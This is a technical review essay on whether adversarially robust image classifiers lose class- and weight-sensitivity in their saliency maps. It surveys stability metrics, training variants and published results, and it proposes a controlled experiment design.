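Stability measures usually compare the maps of images that look alike to a person. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that the compared images should also be ones the network treats alike, because an accurate map should change when a tiny change to the image greatly changes the network's output. In one of their examples, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel value made the network misclassify about half of the noisy images.

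Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness, is the average distance between the map $g(x)$ and the maps of similar images $\tilde{x}$, which must satisfy

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert_2 \le \rho$$

where $F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class. They trained an image generator to produce suitable images, and compared accurate networks with poorly trained ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. The new measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both kinds of network, while the order under an older sensitivity measure changed.

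Kiourti and colleagues make an argument that also applies to adversarially trained networks, though they didn't test any. The same perturbation of the image usually changes a robust network's output less, so its maps may look more stable on older measures even if the explanation method is no better.

But two inputs can have similar logits for different reasons. If the score is $x_1 x_2$, the inputs $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ both score 2, but their gradients are $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$. The new measure would penalise this difference even though both gradients are correct. The researchers also allowed logits to differ by up to 5 in their examples. With the other logits fixed, a difference of 5 changes the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 148.

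They also ask whether robustness and fidelity conflict, because SmoothGrad ranked second for stability and last for fidelity. Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing improved faithfulness, but they used a different measure. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) argues that explanation methods must balance faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and complexity according to the task. These trade-offs arise when someone chooses an explanation for a given network, whether or not the network's predictions are robust.

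Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model also has robust explanations. This seems to conflict with the experiments of Chen and colleagues, who made maps easier to manipulate without changing the robustness of the predictions. The theorem probably needs a stronger kind of robustness than accuracy under attack. It also covers only the stability of explanations when the input changes.

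### Robust and simple decision trees

In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) prove that a model can be both robust and interpretable. They call a model interpretable if it is simple enough to serve as its own explanation, and they measure simplicity by the model's size.

Their first condition is that examples with different labels are at least $2r$ apart in the L-infinity norm. Under this condition, if there are $d$ features with values between −1 and 1, a decision tree with a depth of at most $6d/r$ can classify every training example correctly and be robust at those examples. The proof divides each feature's range into intervals about $r$ wide, which makes the cells too small to contain examples with different labels.

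Separation makes robustness possible, but the resulting tree can be far too large to understand. For a dataset whose label depends on whether an even or odd number of its $d$ features are positive, the researchers prove that any tree with accuracy $0.5 + \gamma$ must have a size of at least $\gamma 2^d$. With 20 features and 60% accuracy, that is more than 100,000.

A stronger assumption guarantees that an accurate risk score exists. A risk score is a model that adds up points for conditions such as "age is at least 75" and compares the total with a threshold. If a linear classifier can separate the classes with a margin $\gamma$, using weights whose absolute values sum to 1, then a risk score can reach an accuracy of $1 - \varepsilon$ with a number of conditions proportional to $\gamma^{-2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$, however many features there are.

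The proof has three steps:

1. The margin guarantees that a threshold on some single feature predicts the label better than chance.
2. A procedure called boosting combines several such conditions by majority vote.
3. Before training, the algorithm shifts every feature of each example against its label. Raising a feature can never lower the total, so a model that classifies the shifted example correctly also withstands every smaller change.

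The researchers tested the method on 13 tabular datasets, most of which didn't fully meet the linear condition. Compared with three other algorithms, it produced the simplest model on nine datasets and the most robust on eleven. Its accuracy was the best or within three percentage points of the best on nine. On the Adult dataset, it averaged 6 terms and 81% accuracy, compared with 414 decision nodes and 83% for an ordinary tree. On a dataset of car evaluations, though, accuracy fell from 97% to 77%.

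These results show that robust predictions and interpretability don't always conflict, but they don't cover the saliency maps of deep networks. A risk score's conditions and weights are its explanation, so changing them necessarily changes the explanation.

### Must a robust classifier have insensitive maps?

None of these theorems implies that the conflict is unavoidable, and an example shows that no theorem could prove this for every dataset. Suppose each class has one image, with the value $M$ at that class's own pixel and zero everywhere else. Let the score for class $c$ be the value of pixel $c$. The smallest L2 attack that makes another class's score equal to the correct one lowers the correct pixel by $M/2$ and raises another by $M/2$, a distance of $M/\sqrt{2}$. No classifier can guarantee robustness to larger attacks for every class, because any two images are only twice that distance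 apart. Yet this classifier's input gradients for any two classes are perpendicular, and they change with the weights.

Subtracting the average logit from every logit doesn't affect a network's predictions or robustness, but it makes the class gradients sum to zero at every image. Unless the gradients are all zero, the average dot product between different classes' logit maps is then negative. Every robust network therefore has an equally robust counterpart whose signed logit maps are not alike on average.

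Subtracting the average can't restore a distinction that the network no longer makes. If only a weak feature separates cats from dogs, a large enough budget forces any robust network to give both the same label, and their maps can become identical, as in the earlier linear example. With a smaller budget, a network could be robust and still tell the animals apart, and its maps could show how it does so.

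## Can changes in training or comparison remove the apparent loss?

If the loss of sensitivity is an artefact of how networks are trained or compared, changing those choices should reduce it without making the network less robust. Several research groups have changed how they train robust networks, and this altered the saliency maps a great deal, sometimes with almost no effect on robustness. But these groups mostly measured how the maps respond to changes in the image. None of them compared one network's maps for different classes on the same image, and only one tested the effect of changing the weights.

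### Smoothing inside a robust network

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared three versions of each network: a standard one, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with a smoothing block near the input. The block blurs each feature map $A$ with a Gaussian filter $G_\sigma$, mixes the blurred maps with a learned convolution, and adds the result to the original:

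$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times 1}(G_\sigma(A))$$

Rapid variation in the feature maps passes into the input gradient, so damping that variation should make the gradient steadier. The researchers computed maps for 1,000 test images per dataset that all three versions classified correctly. In the table, sparsity is the Gini index of the input gradient, and ROS is relative output stability (lower is better).

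| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity | ROS, input gradient | ROS, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 7.26 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 9.19 |
| | With smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 4.25 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 4.48 |
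| | With smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette | Standard | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 5.56 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 5.60 |
| | With smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, and they changed less, as measured by SSIM, when the researchers added random noise to the images. But ROS got worse on all three datasets. Smoothing improved ROS to varying degrees, with little effect on robustness. For the input gradient, it reversed about two thirds of the damage on Fashion-MNIST and four fifths on ImageNette, but only a twentieth on CIFAR-10.

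ROS comes from *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022). For an image $x$, it is

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

where $\phi$ is the saliency map for the predicted class, $z$ is the list of logits, and $x'$ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted class. The division in the numerator is pixel by pixel, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A high score means that the map can change a lot while the logits barely move.

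ROS changes only the image and keeps the explained class and the weights fixed, so it doesn't measure class sensitivity. Like max-sensitivity, it gives a perfect score to a method that always returns the same picture. The improvement from smoothing therefore doesn't show that the maps became more specific to the class.

ROS can also be misleading when used to compare networks. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* used relative changes to compare explanation methods whose maps have different ranges. Suppose noise changes a standard network's map by 60% and its logits by 3, for a score of 0.2. If the same noise changes a robust network's map by 40% and its logits by 1, the score is 0.4. The robust network's map is steadier, but its score is twice as high, which is worse, because its logits are steadier too. Sparse maps may also score worse, because a tiny change to a pixel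 with a value near zero is a large relative change. Some of the damage that Bhusal and colleagues found may therefore come from the score. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately would show how much of it does.

Their theory doesn't settle this either. For a one-layer network with score $H(w \cdot x)$, they prove that

$$\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert \le \sup|H''|\;\lVert w \rVert^2\,\lVert x' - x \rVert$$

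so the input gradient is stable if the score has little curvature. But the map of such a network is always $w$ multiplied by a number. Its size can change but its pattern can't, whereas the pattern is what people look at in a deep network's map.

Mean and median filters brought ROS below the standard network's level on ImageNette, but with Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST they made it worse than adversarial training alone, at 10.18 and 11.94. The study did not include a standard network with a smoothing block, so we can't tell whether smoothing fixes a problem that adversarial training causes or would help any network.

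Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate input-gradient maps for 20 images. The students didn't know which network each map came from. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

| Training | Enough information | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.08 | 2.02 |
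| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| With smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 |

Students who saw the three maps side by side chose the smoothed network's map as the most comprehensible 58% of the time, the adversarially trained network's 27% and the standard network's 15%. Some said the adversarially trained network's maps were sharp but missed structure around the object. The students judged maps for only one class per image, so a network whose maps showed the same object for every class could have done just as well.

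### Equally robust networks with different maps

The experiments of Chen and colleagues show how much maps can vary when robustness stays the same. They measured how the distance between two images' maps changes as noise is added to one of the images:

$$l(\gamma) = \lVert I(x_v + \gamma d) - I(x_t) \rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the saliency map, $x_v$ is the image under attack, $x_t$ is the image whose map the attacker wants to copy, $d$ is random noise and $\gamma$ is its strength. Plotting $l$ against $\gamma$ gives a slice of what they call the loss landscape. A flat curve means noise has little effect on the distance. To keep the number of pairs manageable, they grouped the CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters and took 15 from each, which gave 22,350 ordered pairs.

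Robust networks tend to have a flat landscape for the classification loss. But when Chen and colleagues increased the strength of adversarial training, the landscape for explanations didn't become noticeably flatter. They then added a penalty, $\lVert I(x+\zeta) - I(x) \rVert^2$ with random noise $\zeta$, to the adversarial training loss. A positive weight on the penalty flattened the landscape for explanations, and a negative one sharpened it. These results are for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using gradient times input.

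| Training | Accuracy under attack | Distance before map attack | Distance after map attack | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 35.1% | 16.9 | 6.9 | 41% |
| Adversarial, flattened | 35.3% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 36% |
| Adversarial, sharpened | 34.9% | 19.0 | 7.6 | 40% |

Chen and colleagues consider an explanation more robust if the distance after the attack is larger. By that measure, flattening made the explanations less robust, although the paper's conclusion states the opposite. But the attack removed a similar share of the distance each time, so most of the difference was there before the attack, as Chen and colleagues also suggest.

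The starting distance compares maps of different photographs. Flattening cut it by almost 80%, so these maps became much more alike while robustness stayed the same. Part of the drop may be due to the maps becoming less sparse. If two maps don't overlap, and each spreads a total of 1 evenly over $k$ pixels, their squared distance is $2/k$. Spreading each map over five times as many pixels would therefore cut the distance by 80%, and the flattened network's maps did cover more pixels.

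The result partly supports the view that the apparent loss is an artefact, because accuracy under attack doesn't determine what a network's explanation maps are like. But many of the paired photographs come from different classes, so the image and the class change together.

Stable maps don't require adversarial training. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, trained networks normally but with a learning rate close to the highest at which training still worked. They call this implicit curvature regularisation. Large steps overshoot narrow valleys in the loss, so training tends to end where the loss changes gently with the weights. They prove, under assumptions that include being close to convergence, that the loss then also curves less as the image changes, which makes the input gradient steadier.

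One study scaled each map to length 1 and searched for the small change to the image that turned the map furthest, with a penalty for changing the network's output. The score was the distance between the original and turned maps, reduced by the penalty. Two maps of length 1 at an angle $\alpha$ are $2\sin(\alpha/2)$ apart. For ResNet-50 networks on ImageNette, the average score was 0.61 with ordinary training, 0.21 with adversarial training and 0.10 with a high learning rate. Ignoring the penalty, these scores correspond to angles of about 36, 12 and 6 degrees. Accuracy was also higher with the high learning rate (83%) than with adversarial training (78%).

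This comparison avoids two earlier problems. Smaller gradients can't improve the score because every map has the same length, and anything common to all the logits cancels because the maps are gradients of log-probabilities. But the comparison doesn't include accuracy under attack, so the networks with stable maps may not have had robust predictions. After Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the activation functions of one trained network, it had a score of 0.00 but an accuracy of 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

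The learning rate could thus cause differences between networks that people attribute to adversarial training. This may have affected Santos and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, where only the standard networks differed in learning rate. The learning rate's effect also depends on the saliency method. In vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, the high learning rate stabilised gradient maps but often not maps of the attention between patches.

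### Changing what the attacker may do

Adversarial training with an L-infinity budget approximately penalises the L1 norm of the gradient. *Structured Gradient based Interpretations via Norm Regularized Adversarial Training* generalises this by giving the attacker a cost $h(\delta)$ for each change $\delta$. If $g$ is the loss gradient and the changes are small, the attacker gains

$$\max_\delta \big\{\delta \cdot g - h(\delta)\big\} = h^*(g)$$

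Training penalises $h^*$, the convex conjugate of $h$. Someone who wants maps with a particular structure can therefore choose the penalty first and then work out the attack that produces it.

| What the attacker may do | Penalty on the gradient |
|---|---|
| Change every value by up to $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ times the sum of absolute values, which favours few pixels |
| Change every patch by up to $\epsilon$ in L2 norm | $\epsilon$ times the sum of the patches' L2 norms, which favours few patches |
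| Change values freely up to $\epsilon_1$, and further at a growing cost | $\epsilon_1 \lVert g \rVert_1 + \epsilon_2 \lVert g \rVert_2^2$, called the elastic net |

On ImageNette, the L1 version with a budget of 0.01 raised the Gini index from 46.5% to 56.7% and the DiffROAR score from 1.81 to 2.95. With a budget of 0.10, the maps were even sparser, with a Gini index of 65.5%, but DiffROAR fell to 1.97 and accuracy dropped from 90.5% to 78.9%. Shah and colleagues had found that DiffROAR rose with the budget, so that trend doesn't hold for every training method. An elastic-net version had the highest DiffROAR score, 3.24. Adding the penalties directly to the standard loss, without an attack, did not produce structured maps.

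The study also used an artificial dataset in which the evidence for each class is known. Each image has a region that shows where the object is and a smaller region with the features that identify its class. The standard network's maps highlighted the location more clearly than the identifying features, while the adversarially trained networks' maps did the reverse. When only the identifying features counted as correct, adversarial training with the elastic net raised precision from 16% to 31% and recall from 44% to 66%.

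This is indirect evidence against a loss of class sensitivity, because a map that only traced the object would have highlighted its location. But the identifying features could be relevant to explaining any class, and the researchers didn't compare maps for different classes.

Another version of robust training weakened the attack on pixels that bird experts had looked at, which pushed the network's saliency maps towards the experts' gaze maps. The overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the two kinds of map rose from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. Training several networks towards the same gaze maps would probably make their saliency maps more alike, which a tester might mistake for insensitivity to weights.

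### Training on the maps themselves

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, come closer to class sensitivity because their training loss uses maps for two classes. Suppose an attack changes image $x$ into $x'$ and the prediction from $y$ to $y'$. They measure how much both classes' maps change:

$$D = \tfrac12\Big(\lVert I(x,y) - I(x',y) \rVert_1 + \lVert I(x,y') - I(x',y') \rVert_1\Big)$$

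If each map's values add up to the logit of its class, a successful attack can't keep $D$ small. The L1 distance between two maps is at least the difference between their sums, so

$$D \ge \tfrac12\Big(\big[f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\big] + \big[f_{y'}(x') - f_y(x')\big]\Big) \ge \tfrac12\big[f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\big]$$

where $f_y$ is the logit of class $y$. The last step holds because $y'$ has the higher logit after a successful attack. If the original logits are 5 and 1, $D$ must be at least 2. An attacker who only has to preserve the map for $y$ can leave it alone and raise the logit of $y'$ instead.

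Boopathy and colleagues use class activation maps, which add up the last layer's feature maps using each class's weights. Because nobody knows during training which class an attacker will choose, they average the changes in the other classes' maps, weighted by the probabilities the network gives those classes on the altered image. They penalise the worst-case change alongside the ordinary loss on clean images.

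On CIFAR-10, the two-class versions classified 27% and 29% of images correctly under a 200-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 17% for ordinary adversarial training and 6.5% for a version that used only the correct class's map. With 200 test images, each figure is uncertain by several percentage points, but the gap between the one-class and two-class versions is much larger. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, the figures were 79% and 84.5% for the two-class versions, 89% for adversarial training and 12.5% for the one-class version.

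The maps of classes that the network doesn't predict therefore matter for robustness. But the loss only compares each class's map with the same class's map on an altered image, and never compares the two classes' maps with each other. If the logits are 5 and 1, the maps could be $5p$ and $p$, where $p$ is a pattern whose values add up to 1. These maps would have a cosine similarity of 1, and the loss would not penalize them as long as both stayed the same when the image changed.

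Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, reversed the usual question and asked whether training for interpretable gradients makes a network robust. They took target maps $I(x)$ from an already trained network and minimised

$$L(x,y) - \lambda_d \cos\big(\nabla S_y(x), I(x)\big) + \lambda_m \lVert \nabla S_y(x) \rVert$$

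The second term rewards gradients that point in the same direction as the target, and the third penalises large gradients. The table gives accuracy under L-infinity attacks that allow changes of up to 0.2 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The target maps in these rows came from SmoothGrad.

| Training | MNIST under attack | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.3% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
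| Penalty on all logit gradients | 60.6% | 85.4% | 2.5% |
| Robust network's maps, pixels shuffled | 54.4% | 85.7% | 1.9% |
| Standard network's maps | 56.0% | 84.4% | 1.8% |
| Robust network's maps | 66.9% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial, L2 budget | 73.0% | 90.3% | 25.4% |

On MNIST, even shuffled targets gave most of the benefit, so smaller gradients probably explain much of it. On CIFAR-10, the pattern of the target mattered far more. The useful targets came from a robust network, so the training may partly have copied that network's robustness. Noack and colleagues think copying doesn't fully explain the benefit, because SmoothGrad targets usually worked better than plain gradients from the same network.

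Noack and colleagues also measured the size of the gradients for incorrect classes. In most of their networks, the correct class's gradient was much larger than the others. If the correct class's gradient has length 4 and each of the others has length 1, the average of the others has length at most 1, so the correct class's gradient differs from that average by at least 3. Most of the correct class's map must then be specific to that class. But they didn't compare the directions of the gradients, so the maps for two incorrect classes could still be identical.

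### What the comparisons leave open

| Study | What changed between the maps | Class sensitivity | Weight sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhusal and colleagues | The image | Not measured | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | The image | Not measured | Not measured |
| Mehrpanah and colleagues | The image | Not measured | Not measured |
| *Structured Gradient based Interpretations* | The image, or the weights | Not measured | Measured between separately trained networks |
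| Boopathy and colleagues | The image, for each of two classes | Not measured | Not measured |
| Noack and colleagues | Nothing; they compared maps with targets | Only the sizes of gradients | Not measured |

Even a study that measured both sensitivities could reach the wrong conclusion, because standard and robust networks differ in many ways besides robustness.

| Difference | How it can mislead | Possible control |
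|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The networks make different predictions, so their maps explain different things | Use images that all the networks classify correctly, and include a less accurate standard network |
| Confidence | It affects gradients of probabilities, as well as the Insertion and Deletion scores that Nourelahi and colleagues used | Explain logit differences instead |
| Gradient size | Smaller maps are closer together even if their patterns differ just as much | Scale every map to length 1 |
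| Budget | One budget may not be typical of others | Train with several budgets, including very small ones |
| Norm | L-infinity and L2 training favour different patterns | Use both |
| Architecture and training settings | Layers, learning rate and stopping time all affect the maps | Keep them the same, or vary them for standard and robust networks alike |

Small perturbation budgets matter because the maps may already change at them. In an ImageNet example from Lunk and colleagues, the standard network's map is noisy, but the maps of robust networks approach a sparse pattern as the budget shrinks. A study with only one large budget would miss this. Bhusal and colleagues used a budget of 0.1, or about 26/255, on CIFAR-10 but only 1/255 on ImageNette, so differences between their results on the two datasets may be partly due to the budget.

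### A matched experiment

A suitable experiment could use CIFAR-10 and one architecture, with at least five sets of starting weights for every training recipe:

1. Train standard networks with and without a smoothing block, at two learning rates. Train robust networks with the same options, using several L-infinity and L2 budgets.
2. Save each network at several points in training. This makes it possible to compare standard and robust networks with similar clean accuracy, and robust networks from different recipes with similar accuracy under the same attack.
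3. Choose test images that all the selected networks classify correctly, and fix the pairs of classes in advance. Some pairs should be related, such as cat and dog, and others unrelated, such as cat and truck. If each network's second choice decided the pairs, the comparison could change from one network to the next.
4. For each class, subtract the average logit from its logit and compute the gradient, keeping the signs. Average it over noisy copies of the image and scale it to length 1.
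5. Compare the maps of the two classes. Then randomise all the weights at once and compare the maps from before and after. Use two independently randomised networks as a baseline.

The tester also needs to correct for noise. To do this, the tester can compute the same class's map twice with separate sets of noisy copies. The correlation between the two results estimates the signal's share, $\rho$. If both classes' maps have the same $\rho$, dividing the correlation between them by $\rho$ removes the effect of noise. The two classes' maps must also use separate noisy copies, because shared noise would make them look more alike. When $\rho$ is close to zero, the correction is too unreliable to use.

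The experiment should include more than one saliency method. Williamson and colleagues developed CASE, a contrastive method that isolates the features distinguishing the predicted class from others. On standard networks, it produced more class-specific maps than existing methods. If a robust network's ordinary maps looked alike across classes but its CASE maps differed, the network would still contain the class information.

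The experiment could also test whether the loss is an artefact by trying to remove it. Training for some of the robust networks could include an extra penalty for giving two classes similar maps on the same image. The maps would come from logits with the average subtracted, so that a network couldn't lower the penalty by changing only the part the classes share. If these networks stayed as robust as the others and their maps became as class-sensitive as a standard network's, the loss would be avoidable on that dataset. If not, a better penalty might still work.

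The sample size for comparing training recipes is the number of separately trained networks. Testing one network on ten thousand photographs gives a precise score for that network, but doesn't show whether another network trained with the same recipe would score similarly.
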